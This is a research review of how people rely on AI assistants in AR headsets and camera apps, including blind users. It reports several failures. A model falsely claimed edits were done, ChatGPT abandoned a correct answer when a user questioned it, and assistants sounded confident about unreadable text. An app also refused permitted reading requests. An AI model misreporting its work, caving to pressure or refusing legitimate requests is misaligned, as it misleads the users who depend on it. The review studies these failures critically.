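Compared with no cue, the arrow leads to 20 more correct responses when it is right and nine fewer when it is wrong. It also saves about ten seconds per search, or nearly 17 minutes in total. If every error counts equally, the arrow would be better than no cue as long as it was right more than about 68% of the time. This is close to the 70% threshold that Warden takes from earlier research, below which people do worse with automation than alone.

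But errors may not be equally harmful. Leaving aside the time it saves, the arrow would do more harm than good if each of the nine extra errors were more than about 2.3 times as harmful as an ordinary one. This could happen if the searches where the arrow was wrong were also the ones where choosing the wrong object was dangerous. If the arrow were wrong only once in 100 searches and people behaved the same way, an error on a faulty search would have to be about 46 times as harmful as an ordinary one. So a very reliable arrow is a good choice for finding a jar of paprika, but it could still be a poor one for finding a vial in a medicine cabinet.

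The choice between the arrow and the picture is closer. The arrow gives about two more correct responses per 100 searches, but that advantage would disappear if errors on faulty searches were about one and a half times as harmful as other errors. The picture would also take 25 minutes longer over the 100 searches. Few people would accept that delay to find their keys, but a pharmacist might for a small number of dangerous drugs.

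These figures may not apply to smart glasses. The students lost nothing by choosing the wrong object, so they may have checked less than people would at work. The researchers made the wrong objects look like the targets, whereas an AI model might sometimes mark something obviously wrong. The failures were also spread evenly over the session. A camera is more likely to fail repeatedly in the same conditions, such as at dusk, so the wearer would get a run of wrong arrows just when she was least able to see well enough to check them.

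Showing the arrow and the picture together could let the wearer find the object quickly and then compare it with the picture. Warden's students used pairs like this on the desktop screen and the HoloLens, and made errors in only 1% to 4% of searches when the cues were always right. But she left these pairs out of her analysis of wrong cues, so it is still unclear whether the picture would help people catch a wrong arrow or they would stop looking at the picture once the arrow had shown them where to go.

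## What do people do when a headset assistant's advice is wrong?

Many people follow a headset assistant's wrong advice even when they could catch the mistake, and this seems more common when checking is hard. Only a handful of small experiments have tested this. In one, researchers scripted the AI's suggestions; in another, a working language model answered from a manual in which the researchers had planted errors; and in a third, a model made its own mistakes. The participants wore headsets rather than the lighter smart glasses now on sale.

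### Four coffee machines and 20 seconds

In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) asked 32 people aged 18 to 28 to imagine they were busy employees who wanted a coffee as soon as possible. The participants wore an Apple Vision Pro and stood in a real two-floor building, about 80 metres on each side, which most had never visited. In each trial they had 20 seconds to choose one of four imaginary coffee machines. They said their choice aloud, rated their confidence in it and pointed to where they thought the machine was.

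The best choice depended on the walk and the queue:

time to get coffee = d + 15n seconds

Here d is the walking distance in metres, n is the number of people in line, and walking speed is one metre per second. One more person in line therefore adds as much time as 15 more metres of walking. Each trial had one best machine, two middling ones and one worst.

Participants saw the machines in either an X-ray view or a minimap. The X-ray view drew the inside of the building at full size over the real walls, so people could look through them and see each machine as a cube with virtual people queuing beside it. The minimap, shown in the same headset, was a flat floor plan with symbols for the machines and queues.

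For each view, participants did eight trials without AI and eight with a simulated AI that highlighted one machine without giving a reason. The researchers told participants that the AI's suggestions could be wrong, but not how often, and gave no feedback after the trials. Participants earned 20 cents each time they chose the best machine.

In each set of eight trials, the AI suggested the best machine (worth 1 point) five times, a middling one (half a point) twice and the worst one (0 points) once. Someone who accepted every suggestion would therefore score 6 points over the eight trials, an average of 0.75 per trial.

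### What random choices would look like

Liu and colleagues counted a choice as over-reliance when a participant picked the machine the AI suggested even though a better one was available, and as under-reliance when a participant rejected the suggestion and picked a worse one. Someone who never looked at the suggestions would sometimes make both errors by accident, so the researchers calculated how often each would happen if a person chose at random.

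Someone who picks at random among four machines has a 1/4 chance of matching any given suggestion. The AI is wrong in three of the eight trials, so this person matches a wrong suggestion 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 times on average.

Under-reliance here means picking a worse machine than the one the AI suggests. In the five trials where the AI suggests the best machine, the other three are all worse, so picking at random gives an average of 5 × 3/4 = 3.75 cases. In the two trials where it suggests a middling machine, only one of the others is worse, which adds 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. In the last trial it suggests the worst machine, which adds nothing, so the total is 4.25. Another three trials count on average as appropriate reliance, although she paid no attention to the AI.

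The table compares these figures with the results. Scores and pointing errors are medians, and the reliance figures are averages per eight trials.

| | X-ray view | Minimap | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without the AI | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Score with the AI | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Over-reliance | 1.41 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Under-reliance | 1.63 | 0.84 | 4.25 |
| Pointed to the wrong place | 0% | 8% | – |

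People using the X-ray view made worse choices than people using a map, and relied on the AI less appropriately. Liu and colleagues had expected the X-ray view to help. Map users have to work out where each symbol belongs in the real building, and the researchers thought that removing this step would leave more attention for judging the AI's suggestions. They concluded that the main problem was over-reliance, because 1.41 is well above the random figure of 0.75, while 1.63 is far below 4.25.

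### Following the AI or making the same mistake?

That conclusion needs some care, because both kinds of misplaced reliance were almost exactly twice as common with the X-ray view as with the minimap. Over-reliance made up 46% of misplaced reliance with either view. Without the AI, people also did much worse with the X-ray view than with the minimap. Some people using the X-ray view may have chosen the same wrong machine as the AI because they misjudged the distances or queues themselves.

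Random choice is a poor guide to how often this happened, since the participants did better than random. A fairer comparison is with someone who ignores the AI but chooses as well as the participants did without it. Suppose she picks the best machine with probability p and the worst with probability w. In the two trials with a middling suggestion, she picks one of the two middling machines with probability 1 − p − w, and half of those times it is the one the AI suggested. In the trial where the AI suggests the worst machine, she matches it with probability w. Over eight trials, this gives

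accidental over-reliance = 2 × (1 − p − w)/2 + w = 1 − p

accidental under-reliance = 5 × (1 − p) + 2w

For random choice, p and w are both 1/4, and the formulas again give 0.75 and 4.25. For the participants, the scores without the AI narrow p and w to a range. A score of 0.66 puts p between 0.32 and 0.66, and a score of 0.88 puts p between 0.76 and 0.88.

| Per eight trials | X-ray view, observed | X-ray view, if people ignored the AI | Minimap, observed | Minimap, if people ignored the AI |
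|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 1.41 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Under-reliance | 1.63 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 0.84 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

With both views, people matched wrong suggestions more often than they would have by coincidence. There were about 0.7 to 1.1 extra matches per eight trials with the X-ray view and 0.5 to 0.6 with the minimap. The X-ray view probably made people defer to the AI more than the minimap did, but the difference is smaller than in the raw counts.

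People using the X-ray view made 1.63 choices that were worse than the AI's suggestion, which counts as under-reliance, but they would have made at least 2.4 if they had ignored the AI. Most of their under-reliance was therefore probably ordinary error in a hard task rather than distrust of the AI. These estimates are rough because they treat the median scores as averages.

The best evidence of deference comes from another comparison by Liu and colleagues, which separated trials with right suggestions from trials with wrong ones. With the X-ray view, the median score was 0.20 higher with a right suggestion than with no AI, and 0.16 lower with a wrong one. Both differences were statistically significant. The difficulty of the X-ray view can't explain the drop, because the same people did better with that view when they had no AI. With the minimap, neither right nor wrong suggestions made a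 significant difference, but each person saw only three wrong ones, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

The researchers left out trials in which people ran out of time. This removed 19 of the 256 trials with the X-ray view and the AI, but only eight of those with the minimap and the AI. If someone doubted a wrong suggestion and was still checking it after 20 seconds, that trial would not be counted, which could make people seem more willing to follow the AI than they were.

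Accepting every suggestion would have raised X-ray view users' score from 0.70 to 0.75, even though they would have over-relied on the AI three times in eight trials instead of 1.41. Their over-reliance therefore doesn't mean they should have trusted the AI less. Minimap users scored 0.88 with or without the AI, and accepting every suggestion would have lowered their score.

### Why the X-ray view was harder to check

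In interviews afterwards, participants described problems with the X-ray view. A machine behind a wall could look close even when the only way to reach it was a long walk around. "I think this way is shorter but it's actually longer," one said. Virtual people in a queue also hid one another, which made them hard to count.

The illusion of distance was especially unhelpful in these trials because Liu and colleagues had put all four machines at the same straight-line distance from the participant, so participants couldn't tell which was best from how near it looked. For example, two machines might both be 20 metres away in a straight line. One is 25 metres along the corridor and has two people waiting, so coffee takes 55 seconds. The other has one person waiting but is a 60-metre walk away, so coffee takes 75 seconds. Someone who sees both through the walls and goes by the queues will choose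 the slower one, but she could see the detour on a floor plan.

People also used the AI at different points in their decisions. With the minimap, 22 of the 32 said they usually chose first and then compared their choice with the suggestion. With the X-ray view, people often started from the suggestion and used it to narrow down the options. This was partly reasonable under the checking rule, because the X-ray view made checking harder and less likely to reveal a mistake.

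Difficulty may also explain why this result differs from the searches for brick objects, in which people followed a wrong arrow about as often as a wrong mark on a map. An arrow leaves the brick object in plain view, but the X-ray view changed how people saw the distances and queues they needed in order to judge the suggestion.

Another reason some participants gave was that a suggestion placed realistically in the building seemed more trustworthy. If they were right, people might over-rely on such suggestions even when checking is easy. Interviews in another study, *From Following to Understanding* (2025), are consistent with this. All 16 participants said they were generally sceptical of what language models such as ChatGPT write, but they didn't express similar doubts about the AR instructions they had followed for a physical task. Some described the instructions as part of the task. The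 prototype also didn't show where its instructions came from, which may have given people less reason to question them.

Liu and colleagues can't tell whether realism or the difficulty of checking the suggestion caused the over-reliance, because their two views differed in both. Showing the walking distance and queue length as numbers beside each machine in the X-ray view would make checking easier while keeping the suggestion in the building. If over-reliance then disappeared, difficulty would be the likelier cause.

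Liu and colleagues also suspect that the X-ray view made people think less carefully. People took 13.0 seconds to choose with the AI and 12.1 with the minimap, but they spent part of the 13.0 seconds turning around to find the machines. After the researchers subtracted the time it took to find the first two machines, 11.2 seconds remained, less than with the minimap. This is weak evidence of careless thinking, because they didn't subtract any search time for the minimap, and a person can start judging the first machine while looking for the second.

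The participants felt about equally sure of their choices in all four conditions, even though they scored much lower with the X-ray view.

One clear advantage of the X-ray view was that people rarely pointed to the wrong place after using it. With the minimap, some people chose a good machine but didn't know where it was, and in a real building they might have set off in the wrong direction. Liu and colleagues recommend letting people switch between the two views. Someone could then choose a fire exit on the map and use the X-ray view to find it.

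### Wrong instructions from a talking assistant

The AI in the coffee experiment only highlighted a machine. *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (Rejc, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, tested an assistant that people could talk to while doing a manual task.

Rejc used a system that Madritsch and colleagues had built at Know Center Research in Graz. It centres on the Juice Mixer, a laboratory stand-in for an industrial machine, with six vessels, sensors, pumps and a control panel. A user wearing a HoloLens 2 sees a PDF manual, a chat window and wire-frame cubes that mark the relevant parts of the machine. When the user asks a question aloud, an OpenAI language model answers in text and speech, using its own copy of the manual.

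In the first study, 36 people mixed coloured water in three tasks of increasing difficulty. All had the manual, and half also had the assistant, which was highly accurate. Those with the assistant used it more than the manual. In the first task, they looked at the chat window for an average of 224 seconds and at the manual for 151. They rated their trust at about 3.5 out of 5 after each task, almost the same as the other group's ratings of the system without the assistant.

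The second study had 18 new participants, who all used the assistant. For the first task, the researchers changed the assistant's copy of the manual so that three of the 16 steps were wrong:

- It put the water in the smaller vessel instead of the larger one.
- It said to insert the sensors before putting on the lid instead of afterwards.
- It named pump 3 instead of pump 4.

The PDF manual remained correct. When the assistant answered, the matching manual page appeared beside the chat window, so participants could check the answer against it without searching. The researchers didn't tell participants about the errors until the end of the session. The assistant's instructions were correct in the second and third tasks.

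Eleven of the 18 people followed at least one wrong instruction. Five followed one, two followed two and four followed all three. Overall, the 18 people followed 21 of the 54 wrong instructions, or 39%. The rate fell from 44% at the first error to 33% at the last, a difference of only two people.

This rate is well below the 65% of wrong instructions that students followed in the 1999 desktop experiment on automated aids. But unlike Rejc's participants, the students were doing another task at the same time, so the lower rate doesn't mean people are more careful with a headset or a language model.

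The table compares the people who followed at least one wrong instruction with those who followed none.

| | Followed at least one (11 people) | Followed none (7 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before the tasks, out of 5 | 3.14 | 2.98 |
| Trust after the first task | 2.92 | 2.17 |
| Trust after the third task | 2.86 | 2.17 |
| Steps done correctly in the first task | 69% | 94% |
| Steps done correctly in the second task | 89% | 96% |
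| Steps done correctly in the third task | 77% | 88% |
| Time looking at the manual in the first task | 333 seconds | 289 seconds |
| Time looking at the chat window in the first task | 365 seconds | 291 seconds |

Some of the gap in the first task comes from how Rejc measured performance. A person who follows a wrong instruction gets that step wrong, which lowers their score by one step in 16, or about 6 percentage points. The 11 people in the first column followed 1.9 wrong instructions on average, which accounts for about 12 points of the 25-point gap. The rest must come from other mistakes, some of which may have resulted from the first ones. *RegulAR* (2026), which describes an AR assistant that looks for users' errors in multi-step tasks, warns that errors can cascade when an assistant intervenes too weakly. For example, someone who has filled the wrong vessel may have trouble with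 every later step that uses it.

### Did trust cause the errors?

People who trusted the AI more after the first task had followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.59). Rejc concludes that higher trust may make people more vulnerable to errors. But participants rated their trust after they had met the errors, so the results fit at least as well with the opposite explanation, that catching a mistake gave people good reason to trust the AI less. Before the tasks, those who caught a mistake had trusted the AI about as much as those who didn't.

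The trust ratings taken before the tasks can't settle this question, because answers to different items on the scale didn't agree well with one another. The study also had only 18 participants, so its correlation of 0.59 is compatible with a true value from about 0.15 to 0.85. Trust appeared to fall more among people who caught every error, but this difference was not statistically significant.

A third factor could also explain both trust and errors. The people who followed wrong instructions did somewhat worse even in the second and third tasks, when the assistant was right. They may have been less careful or less comfortable with the machine, and so more likely to make mistakes with any instructions.

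Researchers can avoid part of this problem by measuring trust before each piece of advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which did not use headsets, did this and found that people were more likely to switch to an AI's answer when they had trusted it more beforehand. The correlations were between 0.80 and 0.95, but pooling answers by trust level smoothed out differences between individuals, so trust would predict a single person's choice much less well. The study counted over-reliance only when people dropped their own first answer for the AI's wrong one, which excludes people who matched the AI by coincidence, as could happen in the coffee experiment. But asking for a first answer may make people think harder than they would with an assistant at home.

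Rejc's eye-tracking results suggest that people can look at a manual without checking the assistant's advice against it. The number of wrong instructions people followed was barely correlated with how long they looked at the manual (−0.10) or the chat window (−0.13). On average, those who followed wrong instructions spent five and a half minutes looking at a manual that contained the right ones. They may have been reading a different step, or looking at the correct page without comparing it with what they had just heard. The HoloLens records where the eyes point, but not whether the wearer notices a mismatch, such as pump 3 in one text and pump 4 in the other.

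Rejc found that people who trusted the AI more looked at the manual less across the three tasks (−0.33), and interprets this as less checking. But Rejc calculated that figure by treating three measurements from each of 18 people as 54 separate observations, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Catching the errors didn't seem to take more effort. In the first task, people who followed none of the wrong instructions rated their workload at 8.1 out of 20, and those who followed at least one rated it at 8.5. So mental overload doesn't easily explain why some people missed the errors, at least in a task without time pressure.

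The drop in trust lasted through two tasks in which the assistant made no mistakes. After the first task, participants trusted the AI less than those who had used the accurate assistant in the first study (2.63 compared with 3.51). Almost half of that gap existed before either group began, though, and Rejc recruited the groups months apart. The lower trust did no obvious harm. The seven people who caught every error lost the most trust but still did well in the later tasks. Rejc didn't count how often people rejected correct instructions, so it isn't clear whether they checked the manual more or still followed the assistant despite trusting it less.

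### Mistakes that people never notice

Planted errors let researchers decide what goes wrong and when, but a real assistant's mistakes are more varied. *A Taxonomy of Confabulations and the Perception-Reality Gap* (Chen and Kristensson, 2026) recorded the errors that GPT-5.2 made while 24 people used it to edit virtual scenes in a Quest 2 VR headset. Participants asked aloud for edits such as adding a building or changing a chair. The model replied in text and could send back a revised description of the scene, which the software used to update what participants saw.

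The researchers reviewed all 1,612 exchanges and found errors in 437 (27%). After working on each scene, participants estimated how many errors they had encountered.

| | Arranging an office | Restyling a living room | Planning a city district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges with an error | 24% | 11% | 41% |
| Errors per person (median) | 6 | 1 | 10.5 |
| Errors people reported (median) | 2 | 0 | 4 |
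| Trust, out of 7 | 4.67 | 5.62 | 3.67 |

People reported far fewer errors than the model made. But they trusted it least in the city, where it made the most errors, and most in the living room, where it made the fewest. They may have had a fair sense of how well the model did in each scene without noticing or remembering most of its mistakes. The tasks also differed in difficulty, which may have affected trust too.

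Visible mistakes were easier to notice than misinterpreted requests. Among people who encountered errors in position or direction, such as overlapping furniture, 83% reported this kind of problem in the office and 88% in the city. When the model misinterpreted a request and gave no sign of it, seven of the 12 people affected in the living room reported the problem, as did two of six in the office. A chair that sticks out of a table is clearly wrong, but a sofa in the wrong shade might be the model's interpretation of the request.

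The model's confident replies sometimes hid the problem. One participant read that the model had deleted a chair that was still there. In 28 exchanges, the model wrongly treated a request as already completed and did nothing, much like Meta's cooking assistant when it skipped a step. In the city, this typically happened when the model had put a building outside the permitted area and the user asked it to move the building inside. The model replied as if the building were already inside.

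Such replies may also have led people to misdiagnose the problem. Eleven of the 24 participants said that the model had left objects out of the city, although the researchers found no case of this. The model had falsely told six of the 11 that something was already done. Others may not have found buildings that the model had put in the wrong place. They knew that something was wrong, but someone who thinks a building is missing will ask for another one instead of moving the first.

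Chen and Kristensson argue that people lose track of errors when they become frequent, so designers can't count on users to catch them. In the living room, people who met more errors also reported more (a correlation of 0.71), but the correlation was only 0.15 in the office and 0.30 in the city. With 24 people, these low figures don't rule out a moderate link. Participants were counting from memory, and some may have counted a fault that happened five times in a row as one error. They also had no way to recognise some of the errors. In 20 of the 44 faulty exchanges in the living room, the model misread a technical label for semi-transparent materials as the name of a style.

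The experiment measured what people noticed but didn't test whether they relied on the mistakes, and a misplaced virtual building harms no one. Still, the results suggest that asking people how often an assistant was wrong is a poor way to measure its errors.

### When two advisers disagree

A contradiction between advisers can reveal that something is wrong without showing which one to believe. In *Behavioral and Perceptual Responses to 3D Character and Volumetric Avatars*, De Souza Cardoso, Schwandt and colleagues (2026) showed people in mixed reality two virtual versions of the same adviser. One was a computer-generated character, and the other was a volumetric avatar, made from a three-dimensional recording of a person. Both gave step-by-step instructions for a physical task, and they contradicted each other at certain steps.

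The researchers found no detectable difference in trust between the two advisers. People followed one at some steps and the other at others, and the researchers think time pressure and competition between the instructions strongly shaped these choices. A person may therefore follow an instruction because it came at a convenient moment, without deciding that its source is more reliable.

Both advisers had bodies, so the experiment can't show whether a visible guide is more persuasive than a voice. Some people expect it would be. In *If I Can See You* (2026), a study of how people think about AI companions with virtual bodies, one participant said a human-sized companion would help them trust it more. Participants also thought bad directions would become more dangerous if a companion guided them through a real place, where a mistake could mean falling down the stairs. These are predictions,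 and the pilots' response to a false fire warning showed that what people say doesn't always match what they do.

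## What happens when the user cannot check the assistant's answer?

People in the headset experiments could usually have caught a mistake by looking at the manual, the map or the object itself. Blind people and people with low vision often can't. They also have the most to gain from an assistant that describes what a camera captures, which is why the Dutch regulator named them among those who could benefit from camera glasses.

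The evidence comes mainly from phone apps, with which people took a photo or live video of something and asked about it. A few participants also used Meta's glasses, but the researchers didn't test the glasses. A blind person wearing glasses would have both hands free to feel a packet while asking about it, but still wouldn't know whether the label was in the picture.

### Making sense of a wrong caption

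In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) watched six blind Twitter users go through 14 tweets with automatic captions. Four of the captions were completely wrong. The researchers had warned the participants about errors, and some captions began with a phrase such as "I am not really confident".

In one tweet, Hillary Clinton urged readers to disprove people who say "our best days are behind us". The caption described a man doing a skateboard trick, but the photo showed Clinton walking onto a stage. One woman suggested the skateboarder was an older man, which would fit the message. She had said she only half trusted captions and normally asked her daughter before sharing a photo, yet she would probably have retweeted this one.

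Her guess is more reasonable than it looks. People often post pictures only loosely related to the accompanying text, and someone who can't see the photo has little besides that text to check the caption against.

MacLeod and colleagues then tested different wordings online with 100 blind and visually impaired people. Some heard how likely each caption was to be right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat"), and others heard how likely it was to be wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat"). Two more versions used words instead of numbers, which made no significant difference.

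When a caption did not match its tweet, people who heard about the chance of error trusted the caption less (1.8 against 2.0 on a three-point scale) and found it less helpful for understanding the image (3.4 against 3.8 out of 5). When a caption matched its tweet, they found it slightly more helpful. MacLeod and colleagues therefore recommend wording that stresses the chance of error.

The differences are small, and the analysis appears to treat four ratings from each person as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. A caption can also fit its tweet and still be wrong, as when one reported a bear swimming but the photo showed two otters. The warning is useful only if the system estimates its own accuracy well. The software was 98% sure that an alligator on a golf course was a horse, so a warning that said "There's a 2% chance I'm wrong" would not alert anyone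 to the mistake.

### How often a camera assistant is wrong

Newer models describe photos much better, but their answers to specific questions can be far less reliable than their descriptions. For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) had 20 blind and low-vision people use an iPhone app for two weeks in late 2024. The app, which ran on GPT-4o, described each photo in a sentence and then let users ask questions. About 92% of the descriptions contained nothing false. The table shows the results for the 549 questions that could be answered from the photos.

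| | All questions (549) | Questions about text (156) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, or correct but incomplete | 63% | 41% |
| Contained something false | 22% | 35% |
| The app refused to answer | 11% | 18% |
| The app ignored the question or failed | 4% | 6% |

Excluding refusals and failures, nearly half of the app's answers about text contained something false. Some of these errors were hard to notice, such as a medicine dose of 100 mg instead of 200 mg. GPT-4o is an old model, so this figure doesn't show how often current assistants are wrong.

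People rated their trust at 3.76 out of 5 on average, and gave one of the two lowest ratings in only 6% of completed entries. People typically gave low ratings when someone could find out the truth at once. One man asked whether his cheese had blue mould, and the app told him none was visible, but a friend nearby could see the mould. Without the friend, he might have rated that answer highly.

The accurate opening description may also make the later answers seem more reliable than they are. One participant gradually stopped cross-checking after a run of good answers, much as operators stop checking automation that usually works.

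Even an obvious failure may not reduce trust in the model. People interviewed for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) often blamed their own lighting or camera position for unimportant errors. They were sometimes right, since a bad photo can lead to the same wrong answer as a bad prediction. But users who always blame the photo won't learn what the model does badly.

### Checks that don't need sight

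For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people who regularly used camera apps and asked how they verified the results. Most of the examples in the table come from those interviews.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Touch or sound | A packet that an app called a possible ice pop felt like corn on the cob | Print, such as the dose on two identical bottles |
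| Smell | Food that has clearly gone off | Mould or an allergen with no noticeable smell |
| Prior knowledge | Drinks brands that a familiar bar didn't sell | Any error that sounds plausible |
| A second photo | Errors caused by glare, blur or a bad angle | A mistake that the model makes every time |
| A second app | A detail that the two apps describe differently | An error that both apps make |
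| A sighted person | Most visible errors, such as mould | Anything the person overlooks or can't judge |
| Trying the answer out | A wrong phone extension, which rang in someone else's office | Errors that do harm before anyone notices them |

Prior knowledge can also lead people to doubt a correct answer. One participant doubted that a school staff room had a vending machine, because none of the other schools they had worked in had one. A colleague confirmed that it was there.

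Checking an answer with a second app may reveal a problem without solving it. One person photographed a room, and one app described a clock while another described a hat. The person couldn't tell which was right, or whether either was. Another person wanted to check the order of the buttons on a grill, but the second app was designed to read text and the buttons had symbols.

Sighted people catch the most mistakes, but asking them takes time and may mean showing a stranger a bank letter. According to *More Than Just Access* (2026), blind and low-vision users still keep high-stakes tasks for a person they trust. But participants in the diary study asked the app about medicines and doses, even though the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on it alone. Some may have checked the answers elsewhere.

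Users can check an answer again and still miss errors. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024), 12 blind and low-vision people tried to identify a recognition system's mistakes. They changed the angle, the background and the size of the object in the picture, but found only half of the errors, even when they repeated the task.

Comparing several models may help more. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) gave 15 blind and low-vision people nine images, selected because AI models were likely to describe them inconsistently. For each image, participants read either one description, a list of nine (three from each of three models), or a merged version showing where the nine agreed and disagreed. They had up to four minutes per image to identify anything unreliable.

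| | One description | List of nine | Merged version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims people flagged, per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Incorrect claims they found, in total | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Claims they flagged by mistake, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| How reliable the text seemed, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Part of the increase must come from the material, because nine descriptions contain more errors than one. But people with a single description found very little wrong and rated it highly, even though the same models wrote the single descriptions. When people had several descriptions, at least 94% of the claims they flagged were ones the descriptions disagreed on. Comparing descriptions therefore offers little protection when all the models make the same mistake.

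### Asking "Are you sure?"

Asking the same assistant again is the easiest check but one of the weakest. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, a blind woman held up two spray bottles, and ChatGPT correctly told her that both were ruby grapefruit. She asked whether it was sure they weren't peppermint citrus. ChatGPT changed its answer, and when she asked where it had got "ruby grapefruit" from, it apologised for misspeaking.

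The user's suggestion can also be right. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 418 conversations between 11 blind people and Be My AI, an assistant that describes photos. The assistant told one man that a dog bed in a supermarket cost $699.90. When he asked whether the label said $69.99, it gave the correct price. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues can't tell whether the model read the label again or simply agreed with him.

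An assistant that repeats its answer when questioned can also be wrong. One of the people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed sent Be My AI a photo of themselves on a nature trail, and it described their white cane as a hiking pole. When they asked whether the object was a hiking pole or a white cane, Be My AI repeated the mistake.

Asking "What is the price?" in a new conversation would keep the user's own guess from influencing the answer, though the model might misread the label the same way again.

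### Should the assistant say less?

Blind users disagree about whether a doubtful answer is better than none. One of the six Twitter users, a software developer, lost confidence when he learned how wrong the captions had been, but still said, "I'd rather have more information that could be wrong." He wanted to decide for himself what to trust. The woman who had imagined an older skateboarder preferred to have less information, as long as she could rely on it.

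The case for caution is stronger when people are moving. ChatGPT sometimes told participants "You're almost there!" when its directions were wrong. One blind woman worried that it might say this to someone about to step off an edge. The researchers paraphrased another participant as saying he would "rather have no information at all than misleading information". ChatGPT showed a warning not to use live video for navigation, but the warning disappeared quickly and screen readers, which read the display aloud, couldn't access it.

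Refusals also have drawbacks. ChatGPT suggested that a woman with low vision check a sign or ask someone nearby. She said this could make a blind person feel dismissed, and added, "Nobody really wants you to know that they cannot see." In the diary study, the app refused to read one man's mail but read out another man's letter, including details of his salary. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues argue that such refusals create "artificial barriers" to information that blind people may struggle to get privately.

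These refusals did little to prevent errors because most were for text the app classified as sensitive. When text was unreadable, the app still tried to answer and sounded confident. A developer could make it read clear bank letters more often and guess at blurred doses less often.

The checking rule doesn't help a user who has no way to check. She must either act on the answer or do without it, and acting on it is worthwhile on average when

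r × B > (1 − r) × L, or r > L / (B + L)

As before, r is the assistant's reliability and L is the loss from an error. B is what the user gains if the answer is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct "no mould" saves €4 worth of cheese (B) and a wrong one causes €100 worth of illness (L). She should eat the cheese only if r is above 96%. If a right answer about the colour of a shirt is worth €2 to her and a wrong one costs her €2 in embarrassment, r only needs to be above 50%.

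The user usually knows B and L better than the assistant does, but she has few ways to estimate r. This favours giving her the answer with an honest indication of its reliability, so that she can weigh the risk herself. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest that an assistant asked about fruit could say it is moderately confident that the fruit is ripe and recommend checking its softness and smell. A blind person can follow that advice, unlike "check the label".

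A reliable estimate of accuracy is hard to produce, as the alligator example showed. Blind people also disagree about whether they want one. One interviewee in *Misfitting With AI* thought a low accuracy score would save time by showing when to find a human reader. Another doubted that an app could calculate such a score without the original document to compare against. A third had too much else to do and only wanted to know whether the app worked.

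### When sighted people can't check either

A tourist with a nut allergy can see a Thai menu but can't tell whether her glasses translated it correctly. She can ask the waiter, as a blind diner might. A cyclist may be able to read a road sign but not have time to, and a plumber with both hands on a leaking pipe can't pick up the manual.

Sight still helps users catch many errors. In *NavSight in the Wild* (2026), participants with low vision used an AR navigation app on a phone, and all of them noticed recognition errors by comparing the app's highlights with what they could see. But looking can also falsely reassure someone who lacks expertise. If an assistant describes a mushroom's brown cap and white gills and calls it edible, the wearer can confirm the cap and gills but not that the mushroom is safe to eat, and a mistake about that could kill her.

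People working by feel face a similar problem. In *Lost in Instructions* (2026), AI-rewritten product instructions told blind users to listen for a click that never came and described parts that didn't exist. A sighted person attaching a bracket behind a cupboard might also listen for a click that never comes, and keep pushing harder instead of doubting the instructions.

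## Does showing confidence, reasons or the camera view help users judge an answer?

Along with its answer, an assistant can give its confidence, its reasons and the camera image it used. Stated confidence helps people when it is accurate, but the confidence that vision-language models state is often inaccurate. Reasons can make wrong answers more persuasive unless they also make the answers easier to check. Showing the camera image should help users spot some mistakes quickly, but researchers have barely tested this. Most of the experiments used ordinary computers, often with a simulated AI.

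### What the wearer would hear or see

Suppose a driver at a parking sign with three panels asks her glasses whether she may park until noon. The table shows what the glasses could add to the answer "yes".

| | Spoken | On a small display | Drawn over the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | "Yes, but I'm only about 80% sure." | "Yes (80%)" | A dashed outline around the sign, which turns solid for surer answers |
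| Reason | "Yes, because the permit hours on the middle panel start at two." | "Middle panel: permits from 14:00" | A highlight on the middle panel |
| Camera view | "I read the sign on your left five seconds ago. I couldn't see the bottom panel." | A small copy of the picture, with the time | An outline around the sign it read, with a mark over the hidden panel |

If the assistant has read the sign for the other side of the street, the user can spot the mistake from a picture of that sign but not from a high confidence figure.

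A voice can also express doubt without a number. According to *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026), doubtful speakers typically take longer to answer, pause more, talk more slowly and end on a rising pitch. A designer could give a synthetic voice the same patterns. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier research in which confident wording such as "definitely" raised trust even in wrong answers, while hedges such as "might" lowered it. A cautious tone therefore helps only if the assistant reserves it for doubtful answers.

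### What "80% sure" should mean

An assistant's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often its answers are right. If it marks 100 answers as 80% sure, about 80 should be right. The number could be 75 or 85 by chance, but 60 would mean the assistant is overconfident.

A wearer can't easily check whether an assistant's stated confidence is accurate. She can learn little from ten answers marked 80% sure, even if she finds out which were right, because an assistant that is right only 70% of the time will still get at least eight out of ten right more than a third of the time.

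Calibration alone isn't enough either. An assistant that is right 80% of the time could mark every answer as 80% sure. It would be calibrated, but the driver wouldn't know which signs to read for herself. Suppose a fine costs €100, reading a sign takes €5 worth of her time, and reading it reveals 80% of the assistant's errors. By the checking rule, she should read the sign whenever the chance of a right answer is below about 94%. The table shows what happens over 100 signs if she believes the stated confidence. In every case, the assistant gives the same 80 right answers.

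| Stated confidence | Signs she reads | Errors that get through | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
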